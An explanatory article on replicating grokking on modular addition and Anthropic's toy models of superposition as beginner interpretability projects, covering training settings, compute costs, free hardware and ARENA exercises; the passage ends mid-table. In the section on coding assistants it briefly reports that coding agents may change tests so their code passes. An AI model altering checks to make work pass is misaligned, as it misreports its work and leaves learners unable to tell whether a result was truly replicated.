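# Replicating grokking and toy models of superposition as first exercises in interpretability research

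## Small networks, training settings and what it means to replicate a paper

Interpretability researchers try to find out what neural networks learn and how they turn an input into an output. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes down what the finished formula computes, and it is hard to work out afterwards.

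Two small experiments are common first exercises for people entering interpretability research. In one, a small network learns to add numbers on a clock face and, long after it has fitted its training examples, rather abruptly starts to answer unseen ones correctly. Researchers call this grokking. In the other, an even smaller network compresses a list of numbers and can end up storing more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The learner rebuilds a published experiment, checks whether the results match, and explains what the network does internally.

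Both exercises belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for such work. It must examine the network's internals, and it must support causal claims, which means changing something inside the network and observing the effect. Removing or replacing a part to do this is called an ablation. Researchers look inside because two networks can give identical answers in different ways, one using a general rule and the other using shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Much of the research is motivated by AI safety, though Barez and colleagues point out that the assumption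 that understanding a network will help make it safer remains largely untested.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and extending

The easiest way for a learner to check a graph in a paper is to download the original code and run it. This confirms that the code produces the graph, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. To replicate the paper, the learner writes new code from the paper's description and checks whether the results appear again. An extension changes something that was fixed in the original experiment, such as the size of the network or the amount of training data, to see whether the finding still holds.

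Researchers don't agree on what "reproduced" and "replicated" mean. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' materials and "replicated" when the group develops its own. ACM swapped the two definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so a badge from before May 2020 means the opposite. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on a reproducibility program at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses "replicable" for the same analysis on new data and "robust" for reimplemented code. ACM's current sense of "replicated" fits these exercises and matches the usage of Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, who reviewed 101 papers on the subject in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean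 by "Reproducible"?* (2024).

Students replicate papers as coursework. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, 2020) describes a teaching website that labels each submission as a full implementation from scratch, a run of existing code, or an extension, such as a new dataset, a different variant of the algorithm, or a check of how sensitive the result is to its settings. At the time of writing, the site held 57 reproductions of 24 papers.

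A failed rebuild doesn't show whether the paper is wrong, its text leaves out a setting that matters, or the learner's code has a bug. Contacting the original authors helps. *Position* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning results easier to verify, puts the success rate at 85% when they assist. Comparing against their code also helps, provided the learner writes an independent version first. In an earlier study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff did not open the authors' code so that it could not bias the attempt.

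### Clock arithmetic as a training task

Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 is 13 and dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Modular addition is the same operation with any whole number p in place of 12. With p = 113, a common choice, 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, few enough to write out as a complete table.

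In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at the AI company OpenAI trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations that included addition and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations. They compared the task to solving a Sudoku. They gave the networks each number as an abstract symbol, with no information about its digits or size, so addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task with different labels. On some tables, the networks took up to a thousand times longer to reach near-perfect accuracy on the missing entries than on the entries they trained on. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a setup small enough to describe almost completely. They trained a simpler network on addition modulo 113, worked out what it computes, and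 released their code.

They put a random 30% of the table, about 3,830 questions, into the training set. The remaining 8,900 or so form the test set, which is never used to adjust the weights, only to measure whether the network has learned something general. (Power and colleagues call theirs a validation set.) A network is overfitting when it does much better on the training set than on the test set. One that merely memorized its training questions, for example, would score 100% on them but do little better on the test set than random guessing, which is right 1 time in 113.

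Accuracy is the share of questions for which the network's top answer is right. Training reduces a different quantity, the loss, because accuracy changes only in jumps and so doesn't show which small changes to the weights would help. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to each of the 113 possible answers, and the loss on one question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The overall loss is the average over all questions. An even spread over 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73, so an untrained network should start near 4.73. A loss far above that means the network puts high probability on wrong answers. The loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, for example as the probability of the right answer rises from 0.9 to 0.999.

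Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − γg

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the slopes (the gradient) and γ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Nanda and colleagues used full-batch training, in which each step uses every training question, so their 40,000 epochs are also 40,000 steps. Power and colleagues mostly used random batches of up to 512 questions. When the training set is half of a 97 × 97 table, that makes nine or ten steps per epoch, so a learner comparing the two papers' graphs has to convert between epochs and steps.

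### AdamW and weight decay

Neither paper relies on plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used refinement, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with steep slopes and weights with shallow ones then move at broadly similar speeds. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, part of a standard software library for training networks, applies the shrinkage just before the Adam step:

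θ ← θ − γλθ = (1 − γλ)θ

λ is the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues set γ = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step multiplies every weight by 0.999. A weight that the gradient doesn't maintain shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps and to almost nothing in 10,000. With PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01, the same weight would still have two thirds of its size after all 40,000 steps, so a learner who forgets to change the default is running a different experiment.

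A paper's text can also mislead someone who rebuilds from it. Nanda and colleagues cite *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW. In that paper's formula, the learning rate does not multiply the decay, so anyone who coded it faithfully, with λ = 1 and no further scaling, would wipe out the existing weights at every step. The published value only makes sense under PyTorch's convention, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate.

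Many libraries have used the name "weight decay" for L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. The two are equivalent in plain gradient descent, after an adjustment for the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that they differ in Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Weights with a history of large gradients therefore shrink less than they would under true weight decay. This makes Adam and AdamW different optimizers even with the same decay setting.

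Initialization sets the weights to random numbers before training, and the overall size of those numbers is itself a setting. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, here the starting weights and the division of the table into training and test questions. Runs with the same seed should give the same results, though not always to the last digit. Raff and colleagues note that rounding differs between hardware and between implementations. Several seeds are needed to tell whether a result depends on a lucky draw. Nanda and colleagues show their main result over five seeds, while Power and colleagues used three for most experiments and seven for their measurements of training time. A replication should recover the pattern across seeds, but it can't be expected to match one published curve exactly.

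### Inside a one-layer transformer

Nanda and colleagues used a transformer, the design behind current language models, with only one layer. Its input is always three tokens (the units a transformer reads) in the form "a b =". For example, the correct answer to "100 50 =" is 37.

Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's place. The equals sign has its own symbol. The one-hot vectors for 50 and 51 are as different as those for 50 and 3, so the input doesn't show which numbers are neighbours. The embedding, a matrix of weights, turns each one-hot vector into 128 numbers by selecting one column. The network then adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position. The result is three vectors of 128 numbers, one each for "100", "50" and "=".

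Attention moves information between positions. Each of the layer's four attention heads uses three weight matrices to turn every position's vector into a query, a key and a value, each with 32 numbers. The head scores each of the three tokens for the "=" position by multiplying the query at "=" with that token's key, entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by √32. Softmax converts the three scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The head then averages the three values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix expands the result to 128 numbers, which the network adds to the vector at "=". Before this step, that vector was the same for every question in the table, so any information about 100 and 50 that the network uses to answer at "=" has to come through attention.

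Next comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the 128 numbers in h to 512, one for each neuron, and b₁ and b₂ are adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. W₂ reduces the result to 128 numbers, which the network again adds to the running vector. Without the ReLU, a single matrix could replace W₁ and W₂.

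A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at "=" into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the network's answer is the number with the highest probability, which should be 37 after successful training. Together, these matrices hold about 226,000 weights.

The tutorial *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* demonstrates the division of labour between attention and the MLP on an even smaller transformer, with vectors of 4 numbers. Its author trained the network to reverse a string of eight digits and add 1 to each, modulo 4. Setting the MLP's output weights to zero reduced accuracy on unseen strings from 100% to 17.67%, and setting attention's output weights to zero reduced it to 29.19%, so the network needs both parts for this task. These ablations alone do not establish what each part computes, so the author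 also inspected the attention pattern, which mostly lined up with the reversed positions, and compared the network's outputs before and after the MLP.

### Autoencoders

The superposition experiment uses a simpler network called an autoencoder, which is trained to output its own input. It compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and then produces a reconstruction of the original from it. The loss measures the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. A network that compresses five numbers into two cannot recover every possible input perfectly. It has to drop some information or use a regularity in the data, such as the fact that most of the five numbers are usually zero.

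*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used such networks to study why single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason was that a network stores more features, meaning properties of its input, than it has neurons. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the true features. The researchers therefore made artificial data in which every input number is a feature by definition, chose how often each one is zero, and trained small autoencoders with a ReLU at the output, from 2 features in 1 dimension up to 400 in 30. When features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. A public notebook reproduces several of the figures. Because a rule generates the inputs, someone replicating the work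 can draw fresh ones at every training step, so the network need not have a fixed training set to memorize.

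## Why these two experiments are recommended first, and what they cost to run

The case for starting with modular addition and the small autoencoder rests on four premises:

1. The runs are cheap enough to repeat many times on free hardware.
2. The answers are known, so a learner can find out whether an analysis is wrong.
3. The results change with the training settings, in ways that teach something about training.
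4. The skills carry over to research on larger networks.

These experiments are cheap to run and have known answers, but they prepare someone for research only if the skills carry over. Researchers know the answers because the data are artificial and the networks tiny. Those same features make the networks very different from language models, so the skills may not carry over.

### The recommendations, 2022 to 2024

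The parts of this argument are scattered across a reading list, a set of videos and some course notes, and nobody seems to have put them together in this form at the time.

In October 2022 Neel Nanda, who led the grokking work on addition modulo 113, published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* for people trying to enter the field. Nanda put *Toy Models of Superposition* in the highest of the list's four tiers. Nanda also called it a good introductory paper for concrete projects because the models are tiny, training is short, the core results should be easy to replicate, and the paper comes with a notebook and a list of follow-up ideas.

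Nanda put the grokking work in the third tier, with a conflict-of-interest note and a weaker endorsement: "Maybe a good intro paper to replicate!" (The entry was for the blog post that preceded the 2023 paper.) Nanda valued it as an example of fully understanding a small model and of watching a network's internals change during training, but warned in the same entry that grokking "probably isn't that relevant to real models" and that the techniques don't really generalize. Nanda had a similar reservation about the superposition paper, and advised newcomers to read its opening closely and skim the later material on geometry and learning dynamics.

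Nanda, an early advocate, vouched for the low cost but already doubted how much would carry over. He has since marked the list as superseded, and he changed the advice itself in 2025. Google PAIR, a research group that published an interactive explanation of grokking, made the more modest claim that starting with small models makes it easier to develop intuitions. Its researchers admitted that it wasn't yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models.

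After the 2023 paper came out, Nanda and Jess Smith, one of its co-authors, filmed themselves coding a replication. *Paper Replication Walkthrough* divides the work into three parts. They first train a network on modular addition and see that it groks. They then work out the method it uses from its intermediate values and by reading its weights directly. Finally, they define progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the new ability forms, and follow them through training. Only the first part is about getting the network to train, and most of a learner's time will go into the other two, so the price of a training run is a poor guide to how long the exercise takes.

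One learner's account supports this. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) describes working through the experiment with Régis Schiavi at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers. They had already finished most of ARENA, a free course in AI safety engineering, and did its grokking exercises as an optional extra. Balcells found them "a step up in difficulty" from the rest of the course.

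Some of the trouble was conceptual. The learner has to arrange a neuron's 12,769 values, one for each possible question, in a 113 × 113 grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Balcells found this step the most interesting, but also hard to absorb. In a later step, the neurons have to produce something like the product of two waves, although a ReLU network only adds, scales and sets negative values to zero. Balcells took on trust the course's rough justification, which is described there as "handwavey".

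The notebook also downloads the saved weights from someone else's training run, and most of its code for following the network through training came ready-made. Balcells called the work a replication, but it was closer to a guided analysis of an existing network. That is a reasonable first exercise, but a learner can finish it without getting a network to grok.

### Where the exercises sit in ARENA today

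ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), created by Callum McDougall, is an in-person programme of four to five weeks, with all of its notebooks free online. According to *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), the chapter on transformer interpretability had twelve sets of exercises as of August 2026, including "Grokking & Modular Arithmetic" (1.5.2) and "Superposition & SAEs" (1.5.4). An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a network trained to split activations into many features, of which few are active at once. The organisers rearranged the chapter in early 2026, so older guides may give other numbers for these sets.

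Learners build a transformer from scratch (1.1) and do a general introduction to mechanistic interpretability (1.2) before starting either set. According to Kaieda, the course's code repository lists everything in the chapter after 1.2 as optional, though that note may be out of date. "First exercise" therefore has to mean the first exercise after the basics that resembles research. Kaieda's difficulties were mostly more elementary than Balcells's. They came from tracking the shapes of multi-dimensional arrays as the code rearranged them, and seldom from the mathematics.

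The superposition exercises start with the small autoencoder and end with training a sparse autoencoder to recover its features. Kaieda recommended concentrating on those two parts. A learner who follows them can reproduce the paper's best-known picture, in which five features stored in two dimensions form a regular pentagon.

The announcement *New ARENA material* estimates that each exercise set added in early 2026 takes one to two days. If the two older sets for these experiments are about as long, doing both would take two to four days, on top of the introductory sets.

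AI coding assistants may shorten this. Earlier versions of the course advised against using them for the exercises, on the grounds that people come to understand steps such as the matrix multiplications in attention by writing them out. *New ARENA material* now leans towards using language models to move faster and completing by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. It also warns that coding agents write decent first drafts but may, on later passes, change the tests so that the code passes. This warning matters more than usual when reproducing a famous result, because the assistant has the published graph to aim for, and a learner who only compares the finished graph with the paper's won't notice if something went wrong along the way.

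### Counting the operations in a grokking run

The claim that the runs need little compute is easy to check, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token processed.

The standard modular-addition network has these weights:

- the embedding: 114 symbols × 128 = 14,592
- the position vectors: 3 × 128 = 384
- attention: 4 heads × 4 matrices × 128 × 32 = 65,536
- the two MLP matrices: 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072
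- the unembedding: 128 × 113 = 14,464

The network's weights add up to 226,048 parameters. The MLP's biases would add 640 more, though some versions of the network leave them out. It is worth counting the parameters in one's own network before training it. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a page that shares a trained copy, lists about 2.5 million parameters, roughly eleven times the total implied by the sizes on the same page.

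In a training step, two of the six operations come from computing the network's answer, when each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The other four come from working out the slopes. This takes about twice as much computation because the computer needs the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and also with respect to each layer's input, so that it can pass the calculation back to the previous layer.

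The rest is multiplication:

- 3,830 training questions × 3 tokens = 11,490 tokens per epoch
- 11,490 tokens × 226,000 weights × 6 ≈ 1.56 × 10¹⁰ operations per epoch
- 1.56 × 10¹⁰ × 40,000 epochs ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁴ operations in all

This estimate is slightly too high for the embedding, which looks up a column without multiplying anything, and slightly too low elsewhere because it leaves out the attention scores and AdamW's arithmetic. These errors matter little. Even at 20 operations per weight, AdamW would add about 4.5 million operations to an epoch of 15.6 billion.

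The T4 is a common free GPU (a graphics chip that does many calculations in parallel). Its maker, NVIDIA, rates it at 8.1 trillion operations per second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. At that rate, the whole run of 6.2 × 10¹⁴ operations would take 77 seconds. The T4's rating for 16-bit numbers is eight times higher, but relying on that speed would be a mistake here because numerical precision can change the result.

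### Why real runs take longer

A replication is unlikely to finish in 77 seconds. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* reports times of about 21 minutes on an L4 and roughly 3 hours on a CPU. The L4 is newer than the T4, and Google Cloud describes it as up to four times as fast at running trained models. 575-lab also shares two complete training runs, with a copy of the network saved every 100 epochs.

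| Run | Hardware | Epochs | Time | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the rated speed | T4 | 40,000 | 77 seconds | 2 ms |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | GPU, model not stated | 25,000 | about 2 minutes | 5 ms |
| 575-lab | L4 | 40,000 | about 21 minutes | 32 ms |
| 575-lab | ordinary processor | 40,000 | about 3 hours | 270 ms |

Part of the gap exists because the estimate leaves out the test loss, which the learner needs to draw the grokking curve. The test set has 8,939 questions, more than twice as many as the training set, and running the network on all of them takes 8,939 × 3 × 226,000 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. Measuring the test loss at every epoch, as 575-lab did, therefore adds nearly 80% to the arithmetic. Measuring it every 100 epochs adds less than 1% and still gives 400 points on the graph.

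The rated speed also leaves out the time the chip spends fetching numbers from memory and writing results back. The ReLU step, for example, handles 11,490 × 512 ≈ 5.9 million numbers of 4 bytes each in one epoch. Reading and writing them moves 47 megabytes, which takes about 0.15 milliseconds at the T4's rated 320 gigabytes per second. The calculation itself would take less than a thousandth of a millisecond, so moving the numbers takes about 200 times as long as computing with them.

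Finally, a training step consists of many small operations that the main processor starts one after another, and each start takes a little time regardless of the operation's size. In a large network, the calculations take long enough to hide this delay, but in one this small it can take up a good part of the run. How the code is written then matters as much as the chip, which may be why the two GPU runs in the table differ sixfold in time per epoch.

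A learner can also stop the run early. In 575-lab's run, the network passed 90% accuracy on the test set at epoch 10,017, and its internal representation of the numbers stopped changing by epoch 15,000, so the last 25,000 epochs, 62% of the run, added nothing. Stopping at 15,000 would have taken about 8 minutes on the L4 and a little over an hour on the ordinary processor. But the right stopping point varies between runs. In the run behind *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, the test loss fell between about epochs 13,300 and 16,600, so stopping at 15,000 would have ended the run partway through grokking.

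Anyone who finds even this too slow can use a smaller network. Liu (2023), in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, replicated a version by Andrey Gromov that has no attention, only two weight matrices with a squaring operation between them. It also groks and runs in a minute, but the learner no longer practises on a transformer.

### The cost of the superposition model

The smallest interesting superposition model compresses five features into two dimensions. It uses a 2 × 5 matrix to compress the features, the transpose of that matrix to reconstruct them, and one bias per output, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15 parameters. Even a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the largest size in *Toy Models of Superposition*, has 12,400 parameters, about a twentieth as many as the modular-addition network.

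Training uses each of the ten weights twice per example, at six operations per use, for a total of about 120 operations. A run of 10,000 steps with 1,000 fresh examples per step therefore takes 1.2 × 10⁹ operations, half a million times fewer than the grokking run. Almost all of the running time will be software overhead, and if that is a millisecond per step, the run will take ten seconds. A GPU would help little, and Kaieda found an ordinary processor fast enough for the models in ARENA's superposition set.

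A learner can change a setting in the autoencoder and see the result within a minute, dozens of times in an afternoon, whereas a wrong guess about a setting in modular addition may not show for 20 minutes.

### Free computers in late 2026

Google's notebook service, Colab, is the usual place to start. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a free session lasts at most 12 hours and ends sooner if the user is idle. Google doesn't guarantee a GPU, changes which types are available, and doesn't publish its usage limits. It gives priority to people who are actively working in a notebook, which makes long unattended runs awkward. A 12-hour session would fit 34 grokking runs of 21 minutes each.

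Kaggle, a data-science site, states its limits more clearly. *6 Free Cloud GPUs*, a comparison by Sarı updated in November 2026, lists two T4 GPUs per notebook, sessions of up to 12 hours, and typically 30 GPU hours a week after phone verification. Paperspace's free notebooks are public and stop after six hours. Modal gives $30 of credit a month but requires a payment method and can charge for use beyond the credit.

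Google Cloud will shut down its T4 machines on 1 August 2027, including those in Colab Enterprise, a paid version of Colab. The shutdown notice doesn't cover free Colab or Kaggle. Neither experiment requires a T4.

Interrupted sessions are a more common problem than slow chips. Colab deletes the virtual machine and everything on it when a session ends. A learner who wants to study how the network changed during training needs saved copies of its weights, so the code should write them to permanent storage as it runs. At 4 bytes per weight, 400 copies of 226,000 weights take up about 360 megabytes. In *ARENA Tech tips*, notes for a Recurse Center study group, zachlipp wrote in 2024 that free Colab stopped running whenever a laptop went to sleep. By the second week, everyone in the group who used Colab was paying $10 a month to upgrade, though a T4 or an ordinary processor was usually enough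 for the exercises.

A single run is therefore free or nearly free, but the systematic comparisons that show what the settings do take much longer for grokking. Testing every combination of five weight decay strengths and five training set sizes, with three seeds for each, requires 75 runs. At 21 minutes each, they take 26 hours, which is most of Kaggle's weekly allowance. On an ordinary processor they would take more than nine days. Stopping early doesn't help much, because the settings that delay generalization need the long runs. For the 15-parameter autoencoder, 75 runs at ten seconds each take less than 15 minutes.

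### Three kinds of known answer

Both experiments are supposed to come with ground truth, meaning that learners can check their analysis against an answer known independently of it. Here, ground truth can mean a complete list of the inputs, features that the experimenter has chosen, or a published account of what the weights do.

Of the two experiments, only modular addition has a complete list of inputs. A learner can run all 12,769 through the network at once and measure its accuracy exactly, whereas a language model's accuracy is always an estimate from a sample of possible texts. One of 575-lab's runs ended at 99.84% accuracy on the test set, or about 14 wrong answers out of 8,939, which a learner could print and check for a pattern. The effect of an ablation can be measured exactly too. Having every input also makes it possible to fill in the 113 × 113 grids that Balcells found so hard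 to get used to.

The list contains the right answer to every question but not the method for reaching it. A network that had memorized the whole list would score 100%, just like one that had learned to add.

The superposition model's possible inputs can't all be listed, because its features can take any value within a range, but a learner can draw as many inputs as needed. Elhage and colleagues fixed the features in advance, so there is no dispute about what they are. It is also easy to find where the network stores them. If only the third of five features is present, with value 1, the two compressed numbers are the third column of the matrix, which is that feature's direction. A learner can read off all five directions this way, without any search.

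The toy model is a good test for sparse autoencoders because its true features are known. *Sparse Autoencoders*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the two as the same problem run in opposite directions. In the toy model, people define the features and watch how the network arranges them. A sparse autoencoder is used to recover features that a language model has already arranged, with no list to check the results against. A learner who first trains one on the toy model can compare each feature it finds with the true directions.

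Modular addition doesn't offer this, because the experimenter chooses the two input numbers but not the quantities the network computes to reach the answer. Nanda and colleagues had to discover that the network uses sines and cosines. Even in the superposition model, choosing the features only determines the inputs, so the learner still has to measure which features the network keeps and how it arranges them.

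Both experiments have published accounts of the weights, which are probably what most people mean when they say the answers are known. These accounts are the weakest kind of ground truth because each is the product of somebody's analysis and could be wrong or incomplete. Looking back on the blog post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that a small model and a clean task had made the interpretation unusually easy, and that some details of the model were still not fully understood. This risk is small for the 15-parameter autoencoder, since a learner can print every weight on one line and check the account directly, but for the grokking model's 226,000 weights the learner has to rely on summaries and plots.

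An account that is right for one network can also fail for a similar one. An earlier grokking paper plotted a network's vectors for the numbers along the two directions in which they vary most, and the vectors lay on a circle, like the hours on a clock. 575-lab made the same plot for a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 and saw a shapeless blob, which looked the same before training as it did once the network answered every question correctly. This network had learned four circles of similar size at once, and the plot mixed them together. All four appeared when 575-lab plotted each circle in its own plane. A learner who saw only the blob might well have concluded that the replication had failed.

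The opposite mistake is to find the expected pattern because one went looking for it. A learner can check for this by filling the complete table of questions with random answers instead of the sums. When Liu trained the smaller network on such a table, it memorized its training questions and learned nothing about the rest, because a random table contains no rule. Liu then made the same plots of weights and activations that had shown clear waves in the network trained on addition. These plots showed only noise, both for this network and for an untrained one.

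## Grokking on modular addition: the run and what it shows

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) defines grokking as reaching high accuracy on unseen examples long after reaching the same accuracy on the training examples. The paper also reports the effect in simpler statistical models such as linear regression, so it isn't peculiar to neural networks. Nanda and colleagues also require that the test loss first get worse while the training loss falls. If both fall together, the network has generalized but hasn't grokked.

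Nanda and colleagues point out that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the common claim that a grokking network goes on learning after its loss has reached zero is wrong. Even when the network gets every training answer right, larger gaps between the logits still lower the loss, so training goes on changing the weights.

### Training curves that resemble grokking

In ordinary generalization, test accuracy rises with training accuracy or slightly behind it. Nanda and colleagues saw this when they trained their network on 60% or more of the addition table.

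Double descent is a pattern in the test loss, which falls, rises and then falls again as training continues or as the network gets larger. A grokking run can include it. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell again. But grokking requires a long delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in validation accuracy. Double descent can occur without that delay, in a network that does fairly well on unseen examples throughout.

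The loss can drop suddenly without grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random pairs at every step. The loss dropped abruptly several times as the network learned different digits of the answer. Training and test loss matched throughout, because there are ten billion possible pairs and the network almost never saw one twice. When they restricted training to 700 examples, the same task produced grokking.

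Counting grokking runs also requires numerical thresholds, which differ between papers. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) counts a network as having memorized when training accuracy is above 99% and validation accuracy is below 50%, and as having grokked when both are above 99%. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) requires 98% test accuracy in three consecutive evaluations, and dates grokking to the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) counts any run whose best test accuracy reaches 70%.

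Ootani's rule does not require a delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy. In the runs on addition modulo 10 that Ootani plots, training accuracy was only briefly ahead of test accuracy, so they would barely qualify as grokking under Nanda and colleagues' definition. A learner should record when each accuracy passes its threshold.

### The original finding

Power and colleagues tested a dozen operations on a transformer with two layers, vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. Their most famous graph shows division modulo 97, with half of the table used as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but the model showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000. Validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to catch up, which is on the order of 100,000 epochs at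 nine or ten steps per epoch.

Most experiments in the paper used a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps. The run behind its famous graph used no weight decay and lasted a million steps, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. A learner shouldn't remove weight decay from the smaller network of Nanda and colleagues, which didn't grok without it or some other form of regularization.

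Delays were typically long when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalize in the time allowed. With more data, the two curves stayed closer together. The network never generalized on some tables. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### The standard recipe

Most people who rebuild the experiment today start from the settings of Nanda and colleagues:

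| Setting | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | a + b modulo 113 | Few enough questions to test all of them |
| Network | Transformer with one layer | Fewer parts to analyse |
| Width | 128, with four heads of 32 | Same width and number of heads as Power and colleagues |
| MLP | 512 ReLU neurons | Four times the width, a common ratio |
| LayerNorm | None | Makes the weights easier to read |
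| Training set | Random 30% of the pairs | Enough to learn the rule, few enough to memorize first |
| Batch | The full training set | No random variation between batches |
| Optimizer | AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | Fits the training set quickly |
| Weight decay | 1 | Favours solutions with small weights over memorization |
| Length | 40,000 epochs | Leaves time for slow seeds |

The modulus, 113, is prime, which removes some partial shortcuts. With an even modulus such as 112, a network could use whether each input is odd or even to determine whether the answer is odd or even, ruling out half of the possible answers.

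LayerNorm, a standard component of larger transformers, rescales each vector to a common size. It tends to make training more stable, but the scaling factor depends on the input. Without LayerNorm, a learner can multiply neighbouring weight matrices together to find their combined effect. Nanda and colleagues also kept the embedding and unembedding as separate matrices, while some transformers use one matrix for both.

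Their description of the setup leaves out the decay rates for AdamW's running averages of the gradients and squared gradients, which a learner needs. 575-lab and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* both used 0.9 and 0.98, as Power and colleagues had done. PyTorch's default for the second rate is 0.999, which averages the squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps instead of the last 50. Setting both rates explicitly is safer than assuming the difference is harmless.

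### What a learner sees

Training accuracy rises almost at once, passing 99% at epoch 136 in 575-lab's run at p = 113. The training loss takes longer to level off, and Nanda and colleagues put the end of memorization at around epoch 1,400 for all five of their seeds.

For thousands of epochs after that, test accuracy stays low and test loss stays flat or rises. A test loss well above 4.73, the loss from guessing uniformly, isn't a sign of a bug at this stage.

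The change comes at around epoch 10,000. In the saved run that Balcells analysed, the test loss began to fall sharply shortly before epoch 10,000 and was below 10⁻⁶ by about epoch 14,000. Nanda and colleagues' five networks finished with test losses between 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer. These losses are a better replication target than "100% accuracy" because a network reaches that accuracy well before its test loss stops falling.

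The length of the delay between memorizing and generalizing depends on how it is measured. By accuracy, 575-lab's network took 74 times as long to generalize as to memorize (10,017 epochs against 136). In Balcells's run, the training loss fell below 0.000001 just after epoch 1,000 and the test loss did so at about epoch 14,000, a factor of roughly 14. A replication that reports a factor of only 14 may therefore still match the original.

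The timing also varies with the seed. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports results from five seeds for each of ten combinations of settings. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the mean, and 18% in the worst case. For a mean of 10,000 epochs, that is typically 800 epochs, and 1,800 in the worst case.

Test accuracy may rise slightly before the main increase. *Deconstructing Grokking*, a learner's account of 29 experiments, reports that it reached 17–20% before the test loss dropped at some point between epochs 5,000 and 9,000, and suggests that the networks may already have learned the algorithm by then. A simpler possible explanation is that the networks had memorized the training questions and ignored the order of the numbers. Since a + b equals b + a, such a network would get some unseen questions right. With 30% of the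 table in the training set, about 30% of the test questions have their mirror image there. A learner can check this explanation by measuring accuracy separately on test questions with and without a mirror image in the training set.

### Independent reruns

Several people published reruns in 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained ten seeds on the same task and split as Nanda and colleagues, but with LayerNorm and a learning rate of 0.0006. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used p = 53, with random batches and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

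| Run | p | Training share | Epoch when it fits | Epoch when it generalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 575-lab | 113 | 30% | 136 (99% accuracy) | 10,017 (90% accuracy) |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | 113 | 30% | about 1,500 (loss near 0) | 13,300–16,600 (test loss falls) |
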